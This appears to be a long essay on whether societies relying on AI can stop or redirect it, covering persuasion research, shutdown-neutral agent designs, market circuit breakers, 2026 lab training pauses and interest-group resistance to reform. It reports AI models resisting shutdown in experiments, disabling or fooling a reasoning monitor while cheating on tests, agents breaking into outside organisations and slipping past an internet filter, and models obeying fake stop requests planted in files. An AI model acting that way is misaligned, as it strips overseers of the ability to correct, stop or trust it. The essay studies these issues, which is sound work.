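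Researchers disagree about how much influence the first step has in real life. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists randomised trials, observational studies and simulations in which recommender systems narrowed or polarised people's opinions. It also lists studies that found otherwise, and notes that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

The influence can also reach officials. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents built on language models, names approval fatigue and automation bias as the typical problems of systems that keep a human in the loop. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. A caseworker who has approved two hundred sound recommendations in a week has been trained, without anyone intending it, to approve the next one.

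*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* replies to Christiano's claim that small errors in a corrigible agent shrink over time. It treats the overseer and the corrigible AI as one agent, whose preferences may be a distorted version of what the overseer would really want. The AI can come to understand the overseer's wishes better while nothing improves the wishes themselves. One commenter adds that the AI depends on people's corrections, while people's opinions depend on the society they grew up in, which the AI partly built. Such a process could have more than one stable outcome even if the AI carefully avoids deceiving anyone.

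### How far AI can move its correctors

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly AI systems and skilled human persuaders can shift opinions. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

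The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions further than every human group, beating the ordinary workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' deficit narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

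The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater sent about 54 words after a minute and a half. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

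In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

These effects had mostly faded when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who ignore such messages, or to advice from a doctor or friend.

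For the question of correctors, the main limit is that the experimenters told the AI to persuade. Their explanation of the effect is still relevant to unintended persuasion, because a chatbot answering an ordinary question also makes many claims quickly, and its user is no better able to check them. The decay suggests that a single conversation would hardly alter an election months later. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it, and the answer is decisive for a population that consults chatbots every week.

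Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides of a contest have the best systems, the companies that supply them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. They also mention that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, which would violate the 2015 condition in its original form.

### When the system learns from the people it advises

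Qiu and colleagues studied how people and language models repeatedly influence each other. Models learn from what people write and prefer, people take advice from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people then write and prefer. The researchers hypothesised that this loop reinforces existing beliefs until a population becomes stuck in a false one.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes her own measurements, which are noisy but correct on average. The AI combines everyone's estimates and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with her own measurements. But she treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier estimate. She therefore counts that estimate twice and reports the result to the AI, which passes the inflated confidence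 on to everyone.

Whether the estimates reach the truth depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to people's beliefs and λ₂ the weight people give to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above 1, the double counting outgrows the new measurements, and the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 people, weights just over a tenth on both sides cross this threshold. A larger population doesn't necessarily cross it, because people tend to trust each source less as the group behind it grows.

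Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model played both 100 people with opinions on four contested subjects from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported them back. On all four subjects, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But simulated people may not change their minds as real people do, and these ones received no new evidence about the world.

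The team then looked for evidence of the loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and tested whether its trend turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one. It did at all three version changes they could examine. The trend over the whole year was less clear, since variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures shifted downwards after updates, but only two of the shifts were statistically significant.

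Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The data also record what people typed to a chatbot, which can change even if their beliefs don't. For example, a new version may attract different tasks. The mathematical result is firmer, but it holds only under its assumptions, which fit less well when people check facts with sources outside the loop.

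### How such influence would show

Asking people whether they feel manipulated would reveal little, because Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were poor at recognising false claims. Qiu and colleagues propose falling diversity of opinion as an early sign, since in their simulations it appeared well before opinions settled. This sign is not enough by itself, because people in the same mathematical model also converge when the trust weights are low, and then they converge on the truth. For example, a country has not lost its ability to correct itself just because nearly everyone there agrees that smoking causes cancer.

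The timing of a change is more informative. If opinion on benefit fraud shifts when a chatbot or news app is updated, while the amount of fraud stays the same, the update is a plausible cause. Random assignment would give stronger evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for only some users. This experiment would still miss effects that reach everyone, because people who never use a chatbot hear its claims from those who do.

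The welfare agency could use an easier comparison. Caseworkers could decide a random sample of claims before seeing the system's recommendation, and the agency could compare these decisions with the ones they make after seeing it. If caseworkers refuse far more claims once they have seen the recommendation, and independent reviewers find that the extra refusals were wrong, the system is shaping the people who are supposed to correct it. Voters' beliefs need to be checked against audits of fraud and wrongful refusals, done by a body that collects its own evidence instead of relying on the agency's figures.

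## Deciding between stopping and redirecting

Suppose the comparison shows that the welfare agency's system refuses too many claims and that caseworkers have been going along with it. The minister can order a shutdown, which stops all or part of the system, or a redirection, which changes the system's goals while it keeps running. A redirection could, for instance, penalize the system as heavily for a wrongful refusal as for an overpayment.

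The 2015 definition of corrigibility covers both stopping and redirecting, which are hard to separate in a single agent. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that a shutdown can be thought of as a change of goal, and a change of goal as a shutdown followed by replacement with a different agent. But to stop the system, the minister only has to know that it is doing more harm than its absence would, while to redirect it, she has to know what it should do instead.

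### An agent with no stake in how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) addresses shutdown alone. He assumes that developers may fail to give an agent the goals they intended, and proposes a simpler property that would still let them turn it off. The property is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps before that. An agent with this property prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent always picks an option it prefers, and picks at random when it has no preference.

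Outside a laboratory, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it runs and can only shift the odds. Thornley therefore also assumes that a competent agent won't give up anything to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them. He compares the agent to a customer whose free ice cream flavour is decided by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley proves from POST, this assumption and a few technical conditions that the agent never gives up anything to make a longer or shorter run more likely.

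His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it lets them, it makes one paperclip immediately and has a 10 percent chance of running for a second period, in which it would make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but raises its chance of a second period to 90 percent.

| | Agent allows shutdown | Agent resists shutdown |
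|---|---|---|
| Runs for one period | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Runs for two periods | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected total would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options one row at a time, because it doesn't care which row it ends up in. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each row, so it doesn't resist. By the same reasoning, it won't give up paperclips to bring its shutdown forward.

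Thornley discusses gaps in the rule. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off button because the site is convenient, and so block its own shutdown without trying to. He recommends giving people several ways to stop it. An agent might also treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its power, and expect to make ten paperclips in the second period instead of two. Resisting then looks better in the second row and worse in the first, so the rule doesn't settle whether to resist. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power.

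To make the agent useful, Thornley extends the rule so that the agent adds up an action's value at each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user one dollar now or three dollars in the next period. Taking the dollar now is worth one whether the agent runs for one period or two, for a total of two. Waiting is worth nothing if it runs for one period and three if it runs for two, for a total of three, so the agent waits. That is sensible in his example, where the chance of shutdown after one period is 1 percent. But the agent would also wait if the chance were 99 percent, and its user would then get three cents on average instead of a dollar. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of outlasting a shutdown command as guaranteed.

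Thorstad also objects that following the rule makes agents perform worse. He discusses *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to follow Thornley's rule in small board games where they collect coins. The agents scored near the maximum on two measures: how evenly they spread their choices over the possible game lengths, and what share of the available coins they collected given the length they got. Thorstad imagines a two-move game in which pressing a button adds three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects every coin, while a neutral agent presses it only some of the time. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the number of coins beyond the second move increases. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax.

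The game exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the agent can choose the game's length outright, and Thornley argues that an agent outside the game would not choose at random. But part of the problem remains, since an office assistant built on this rule would not spend ten dollars to renew its licence partway through the payroll unless it had another reason to, such as an order from the manager.

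Thorstad also narrows the problem to whether agents will shut down on request when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He drops the requirement that they never try to bring about a shutdown, since an agent about to do grave harm perhaps should. He thinks the request itself can change what an agent wants. His dog wants to eat the foul things it picks up, but drops them when asked. Similarly, an agent that hears an urgent request to stop learns that carrying on may be dangerous. This only helps if the agent cares about the danger or about what people want, and Thorstad replies that anyone who assumes it cares about neither must defend that assumption. The narrower problem matters for arguments about extinction, but it leaves out most of the stops a society needs, such as the minister's power to halt wrongful refusals of benefits.

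An agent that is willing to stop still has to know who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and tested how seven AI models responded. On one set of command-line tasks, when the models couldn't check where a request came from, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4 percent of genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests planted in files it was reading. Fable 5 stopped for only one of the fakes but ignored 23 percent of the genuine requests. When the models had a tool for checking the operator's signature, Fable 5 ignored none of the genuine requests on these tasks. A system that anyone can stop is also dangerous, particularly if people depend on it for their income.

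### A goal that accepts a new goal

Hudson aims for an agent that also lets people change its goal. Her starting example is again a board game, in which an agent must reach a target by crossing a square that may send it a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the board disables the square. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and ignores any request. If the designers forbid it to ignore requests, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for obeying, it goes back over the square to provoke a request. The designers want it to walk straight to the target and stop if asked.

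Hudson's method lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent the request. For each action, the designers estimate how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took that action and refused all updates. They give the agent that amount as a reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, and train it to care only about this immediate reward. They also add a small bonus for accepting updates. The reward for an action *a* in a situation *s* is therefore *Q*(*s*, *a* with refusal), plus a bonus δ if the agent accepts, where *Q* is the long-run value under the original goal.

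For example, suppose that walking straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, because a request may stop it on the way. Pressing the button first is worth 9 either way, because no request will then come. The bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
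| Walk straight, accept requests | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now takes the route it would have taken anyway and accepts a request if one comes. The method resembles utility indifference, an older design that makes an agent expect the same value whether or not it is shut down.

Hudson proves that the construction works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. Until a request arrives, an agent with the new goal does as well as one with the original, and it also lets people interrupt it in the middle of an action. If the agent loses nothing by blocking updates, however, the new goal doesn't discourage this. Designers therefore have to make sure that interfering with the channel causes the agent at least a small loss. An agent that accepts every update can still do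 serious damage before anyone sends one.

Two board games and a test on language models support the theory. In one game, the agent earned rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to picking fruit as if there would be no update while still accepting the update when it came. Agents with a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised piece and receive the update.

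To test the method on language models, Hudson gave three of them coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. She told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw that they meant to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor and were told simply to pass the tests, they disabled it in 73.4 percent of runs. When the instructions described the transformed goal, they did so in 1.0 percent. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 percent to 0.1 percent. The models were easier to correct but no more honest, since they still cheated in about nine runs out of ten, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. Hudson changed only the instructions, not the training. The correction in this test was a shutdown, so the evidence that the method works for a change of goal comes from the fruit game.

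In that game, the researcher also knew what the new goal should be. The welfare minister may not.

### What a stop means for a society

When the office manager switches off her assistant, it does nothing, and the office works without it until she switches it on again. A whole society can't be switched off, because its people still need food, housing and medical care the next morning. A stop can only apply to one part of the society, usually for a limited time, while everyone else works around the gap. Thornley and Hudson don't discuss societies, so this contrast is an inference from their models.

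Stopping one part of a society usually redirects the whole. If a minister switches off the benefits system, claims keep arriving. Caseworkers could decide them by hand, the agency could keep paying last month's amounts, or it could pay nobody. These are three different welfare policies, and a minister who orders a shutdown without choosing one will get one by default. In Thornley's model, nothing comes after the shutdown, so the agent's designers don't face this choice.

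An agency can also make a system hard to shut down without meaning to. If it dismisses its caseworkers because the system does their work, a later minister may find that she can't shut the system down without leaving that work undone.

### Four trading halts

Stopping one part of a society is sometimes routine. American stock exchanges have had a rule for halting the whole market since 1988, and used it four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (MWCB Working Group, 2021) describes how the rule works. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in shares and share options stops across the country for 15 minutes. At 13 percent it stops for another 15 minutes, and at 20 percent it stops for the rest of the day. After 3:25 in the afternoon, only the 20 percent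 trigger applies.

The halts came on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, all at the 7 percent level. Three came within six minutes of the market's opening, and the one on 16 March came after one second, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auction. Each time, the exchanges began reopening auctions exactly 15 minutes later.

The halts didn't reverse the falls, and the exchanges hadn't designed them to. The index closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12 and 5.2 percent on the four days. The exchanges stopped trading, but redirection had to come from the institutions that could change the conditions behind the selling, and these kept working. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced a lending facility for short-term debt on 17 March, and the administration backed direct payments to individuals. The index rose 6 percent on 17 March but hit the trigger again the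 next day.

A halt that traders can see coming might make matters worse. Someone who fears being unable to sell after a 7 percent fall has a reason to sell at 6 percent, and if enough people do this, they cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Soon after the price falls of March 2020, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that they looked large and seemed to speed up towards the threshold, but cautioned that it was hard to know what would have happened without one. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study on the website of the exchanges' trade body, used detailed trading records but found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) had also found that trading slowed as prices neared the trigger, in 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading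 venues, though these were not market-wide halts.

The evidence therefore leans against a rush, although there were only four halts, and the one on 16 March left traders almost no time to rush after the market opened. The evidence on what happened after the halts is mixed. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* reports steadier returns and lower trading costs. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but more people bought the shares that had fallen hardest. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so they were judging their own rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission made the rule permanent in March 2022,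 in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at two AI companies in the summer and autumn of 2026 lasted longer and followed no such public timetable. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios (August 2026). The pause covered deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to prepare a model for release. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

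Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk training environments. The company had disclosed a month earlier that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

Both companies kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its pauses, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the delayed run.

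OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). It stopped that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, including training and evaluation. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, so a company that pauses may also see its competitors continue.

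Like the trading halts, these stops covered one activity for a time, but they differ in what has to happen before work resumes. A trading halt can serve its purpose whether the share price recovers or falls further after 15 minutes, but a training run that restarts with the same faulty safeguards will run into the same trouble. Within a month of the end of the August pause, another agent had escaped its limits. The pause may still have prevented other incidents, but a pause only helps fix faulty safeguards if people use the time to repair them.

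### Three things to find out before choosing

Anyone deciding between stopping and redirecting should find out what would be lost by stopping, whether there is a rule for restarting, and whether anybody knows what the new direction should be.

The harm done by stopping a system depends on who relies on it and what would take over its work. Suppose the welfare agency's system decides 1,000 claims a day and refuses 200, 50 of them wrongly, while the remaining caseworkers can decide 300 a day. If the minister shuts the system down, 700 households a day join a queue, and after ten working days 7,000 are waiting. That is probably worse than 50 wrongful refusals a day. But she could stop only the refusals. The system would go on approving claims, and the caseworkers would decide the 200 it would have refused, ideally without seeing its reasons, so nobody would have to queue. When a full shutdown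 seems too harmful, it is worth looking for a partial one like this.

A restart rule can set a time or a condition. A fixed time suits a stop meant to let people reassess the situation, as in the stock market, and it lets everyone plan for the restart. Exchanges also rehearse their halts in industry-wide tests four times a year. A condition suits a stop that allows for a repair. It is better if someone other than the operator decides whether the condition has been met, because the operator loses money every day the system is idle. Without either kind of rule, a stop may end as soon as the pressure to resume is strong enough, or it may never end, in which case the fallback becomes the new policy without anyone having chosen it.

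To know the new direction, and not only dislike the present one, the minister would need evidence that a changed system makes fewer errors, for instance from a trial in one district. The correctors would also have to agree that they want fewer errors of this type. The choice between stopping and redirecting depends mainly on cost and on whether the new direction is known.

| | The new direction is known | The new direction is not yet known |
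|---|---|---|
| **A stop costs little** | Stop, make the change and restart | Stop, and set a date for deciding |
| **A stop costs a lot** | Redirect the system while it runs | Stop only the harmful part, and try out changes on a small scale |

A stop is most useful in the top right-hand cell. In a society, though, stopping is seldom a neutral way to wait. Suppose the parliament whose votes went round in a circle switches off refusals until it can agree, and caseworkers take them over. It has adopted something very close to the caseworker check, and the members who favoured that option have a reason to let the talks drag on. If the stop lapsed on a set date unless parliament renewed it, their advantage would be weaker, but members who want the old system back could then wait for that date.

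## Finding out who or what would resist

Some members of parliament have a reason to prolong the stop on refusals, and others have a reason to wait for it to lapse. Both groups can do so without disobeying anyone. A minister who orders a correction needs to know beforehand who or what will oppose it, because a remedy for software that resists correction does nothing about an uncooperative supplier or a worried electorate. Research on single agents has concentrated on resistance from the software.

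### Why an agent might guard its goal

Suppose the office assistant has one fixed goal, to pay as many invoices on time as it can, and expects to pay 1,000 next month. The manager is worried about fraud and plans to change the goal so that the assistant holds each invoice until she has checked it. The assistant predicts that it would then pay only 300 on time. It judges the change by its current goal, the only one it has, and by that goal the change is worse by 700 invoices. Even if preventing the change meant paying 50 fewer invoices on time, the assistant would serve its current goal better by preventing it. It could reach this conclusion without malice or a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, after which the assistant expects to pay no invoices at all.

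For this to work, the goal has to be stable, so that the assistant ranks outcomes the same way from one day to the next. The assistant has to foresee the change and its consequences. It also needs some power over whether the change happens, which a program that only fills in forms doesn't have.

Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that self-preservation helps with so many goals that most capable agents are likely to pursue it. But if the assistant also cares about doing what the manager wants, resisting her helps with the invoices but goes against that other goal. Whether it resists then depends on how much it cares about each goal, which Bostrom's argument doesn't establish.

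Thornley made the argument more exact in 2024 with a model in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He proved that, under six conditions, the agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Thorstad mainly objects to the condition that the agent cares only about what follows and not about whether it has interfered with the button. He argues that an agent with any respect for its manager's wishes would care about interfering once she had asked it to stop.

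Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) started instead from how agents learn. Training covers only some of the situations an agent will meet, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in those. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals. Some of the goals would make the agent shut down in a new situation. Swapping the value such a goal gives to being off with the value it gives to another state that the agent could keep returning to creates a new goal that fits the training equally well. With the new goal, an agent with enough concern for the distant future would avoid shutdown. If there are ten such states, each goal that leads to shutdown has ten counterparts that don't.

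Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. Today's AI models also apply what they learned to new cases, though not perfectly. The proof therefore shows what would follow if training taught an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations, but current models do learn something about them.

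### What the experiments measured

Thorstad also discusses what he considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance, by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2026). They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that deactivated it. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

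Instructions greatly changed how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if shutdown interrupted their task left Grok 4 at 67 percent. Telling it that this instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2 percent.

Thorstad doesn't find the original rates surprising, since the researchers told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that the task involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from one model. According to Thorstad, a team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should let the shutdown happen. Telling the models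 that they were being shut down to make way for a more capable system worked equally well.

These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, but Biyani and colleagues provide some evidence that they don't explain all of it. In their main tests, all seven models could check the operator's signature before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse. Each model faced 50 recorded tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request at each of ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. Two of the collections are standard benchmarks for software agents, and the third contains real conversations between developers and AI tools.

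The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on the other, and 1.4 percent on the real conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, had the highest failure rate of any model, at 11.7 percent. On the real conversations, 61 percent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. These failures were less than 1 percent of all responses there, but in those cases the models had little reason to doubt who was asking.

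The models' explanations for not complying mostly concerned the work or the authority of the request. On the benchmark with the most failures, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, while in the real conversations it was that the task came first. Some models were warned that their budget was nearly exhausted and told to stop, but treated the warning as a reason to finish quickly. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in 1.6 percent of tests at the start of one benchmark's recordings and 6.1 percent near the end, which is consistent with a reluctance to abandon nearly finished work. However, a model's explanation doesn't establish its motive, and in about half of the failures on that benchmark the models gave no explanation.

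Neither experiment shows an agent guarding its goal against change, because both teams tried only to stop the models. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests whether an agent complies with a shutdown request, not whether it prevents one. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals that the researchers or developers had just given them, and an agent with a misaligned goal it acquired in training might behave differently. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that some models sometimes put finishing a task ahead of obeying an order to stop, and that clear instructions and a way to verify them greatly reduce how often this happens.

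### Members who protect what they have

A collective can resist correction without having a goal of its own. The economic research on this is about tariffs and privatisation, so applying its findings to societies that rely on AI is an inference.

Suppose the minister wants the benefits system to treat a wrongful refusal as seriously as an overpayment. The company that supplies the system earns a fee for every claim decided without a caseworker. The finance ministry has already budgeted for the money that the refusals save. The head of the agency won promotion by shortening the queue. Each of them can find a reasonable objection to some detail of the plan, and together these objections keep the refusals in place, even though none of these people needs to want the poor to go without benefits.

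Rodrik's 1996 survey, *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, describes this pattern in developing countries that had sheltered their industries from foreign competition. The policies lasted despite mounting evidence that they were inefficient, and the businesses and workers they protected resisted reform. Rodrik also suggests a rough way to measure how difficult a reform will be, by dividing the money it moves between groups by the amount it adds to total income. In his example, removing a 50 percent tariff on a product moves about five pesos for every peso gained. If correcting the benefits system moved 50 million a year from the supplier and the treasury to claimants and saved 10 million in appeals, its ratio would also be five.

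People may hold out even when everyone would gain from a settlement. Rodrik describes a model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen in which delay hurts two groups, but the group that gives in first bears more of the burden of the settlement. Neither knows how much the delay is hurting the other, so each waits for the other to give in. An agency and its supplier could both know that a system has to be rebuilt and still spend years waiting for each other in this way.

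A severe crisis can make reform easier because nearly everyone gains from ending it, and a government can attach other reforms to the rescue. If recovery raised everyone's income by a tenth, the ratio in Rodrik's tariff example would fall from five to well below one. But he warns that the claim that crises cause reform is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a crisis without reform was not yet bad enough. Correction that comes only after a disaster also does little for the people harmed before then.

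### The users who defended GPT-4o

Sometimes people want to keep the AI system itself. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please.

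On 29 January 2026, in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), OpenAI announced a second attempt to retire GPT-4o. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, including creative work, to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o in some respects. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on any given day. OpenAI removed it and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, but according to the announcement, software developers can still use it.

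None of these accounts mentions any resistance by the model. Even if GPT-4o had passed every shutdown test, its first retirement would still have lasted only a day, because its users defended it and the company listened to them. The users were not obviously wrong to object to a decision that affected them. But if OpenAI had withdrawn the model because it was harming some of them, the same protest would have delayed the remedy.

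The second attempt came with two weeks' notice, when few people still chose the model. Techzine reports that OpenAI thought its newer models had improved enough to make the move workable. We can't tell from OpenAI's experience which of these made the difference. A government might find it harder to retire a system this way, because it can't keep an old benefits system running for the few people who prefer it without treating claimants unequally.

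### Competition leaves those who did not yield

Competition can prevent a correction even if every organisation would be willing to make it. Suppose 100 companies decide benefit claims for local authorities, and 50 of them have a person check each refusal. Checking costs money, and the authorities accept the cheapest bid. If each year a fifth of the companies that still check lose their contracts to companies that don't, only about five of the 50 will be left after ten years, though no company has changed its mind and nobody planned the result. A minister who then consulted the industry would find almost all of it opposed to human checks, and few people who still knew how to do them.

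*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to the whole economy. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind companies that let AI systems decide, and decision-makers who resist the pressure would eventually lose their positions to those who don't. It also argues that companies and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before AI can replace them, which makes that replacement more likely.

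The argument about the office assistant depended on the assistant being able to foresee a change and having a reason to prevent it. Competition can prevent a change even when no one has that foresight or motive, so persuasion does little good. If the minister convinced one of the surviving companies to hire checkers again, its bids would rise and it would probably lose its contracts too.

The pressure against checking exists only if checking costs companies more than it earns them, so it would disappear if the authorities paid for accuracy or if the law required every company to check. The law would have to cover all the competitors, though, which is difficult when some of them are in other countries. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect this pressure from AI but doesn't measure it.

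### Voters who would gain and still vote no

A majority of voters can also reject a correction that would benefit most of them, even if nobody lobbies against it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) explain how in *Resistance to Reform*. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with 100 voters, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper.

Suppose the government proposes to replace its benefits system with one that would leave 51 voters better off by 5 each and 49 worse off by 1 each. The gains add up to 255 and the losses to 49. If all the voters knew which group they were in, the proposal would pass by 51 votes to 49.

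But suppose only 49 of the winners know that they would win. The other 51 voters consist of the last two winners and all 49 losers, and none of them can tell which they are. Each of them can expect, on average,

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −39 / 51 ≈ −0.76.

So all 51 vote no, and the proposal fails by 51 to 49, even if all the voters know that most of them would gain. None of them has to be irrational or afraid of risk.

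In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, a reform would benefit 60 percent of the population. Two fifths work in a sector that is certain to gain. The other three fifths know only that one in three of them will gain and the rest will lose the same amount. They therefore expect a loss, and as the majority they vote the reform down.

The problem can arise when only some voters know how they would fare. If none of the 100 knew, each would expect to gain about 2, and the proposal would pass unanimously. With these numbers, it fails only when 42 to 49 of the winners know who they are, and the vote is tied when 50 know. But partial knowledge is common. People whose claims the present system has wrongly refused can be fairly sure they would gain from a better one, while people who have never claimed have little idea whether they would.

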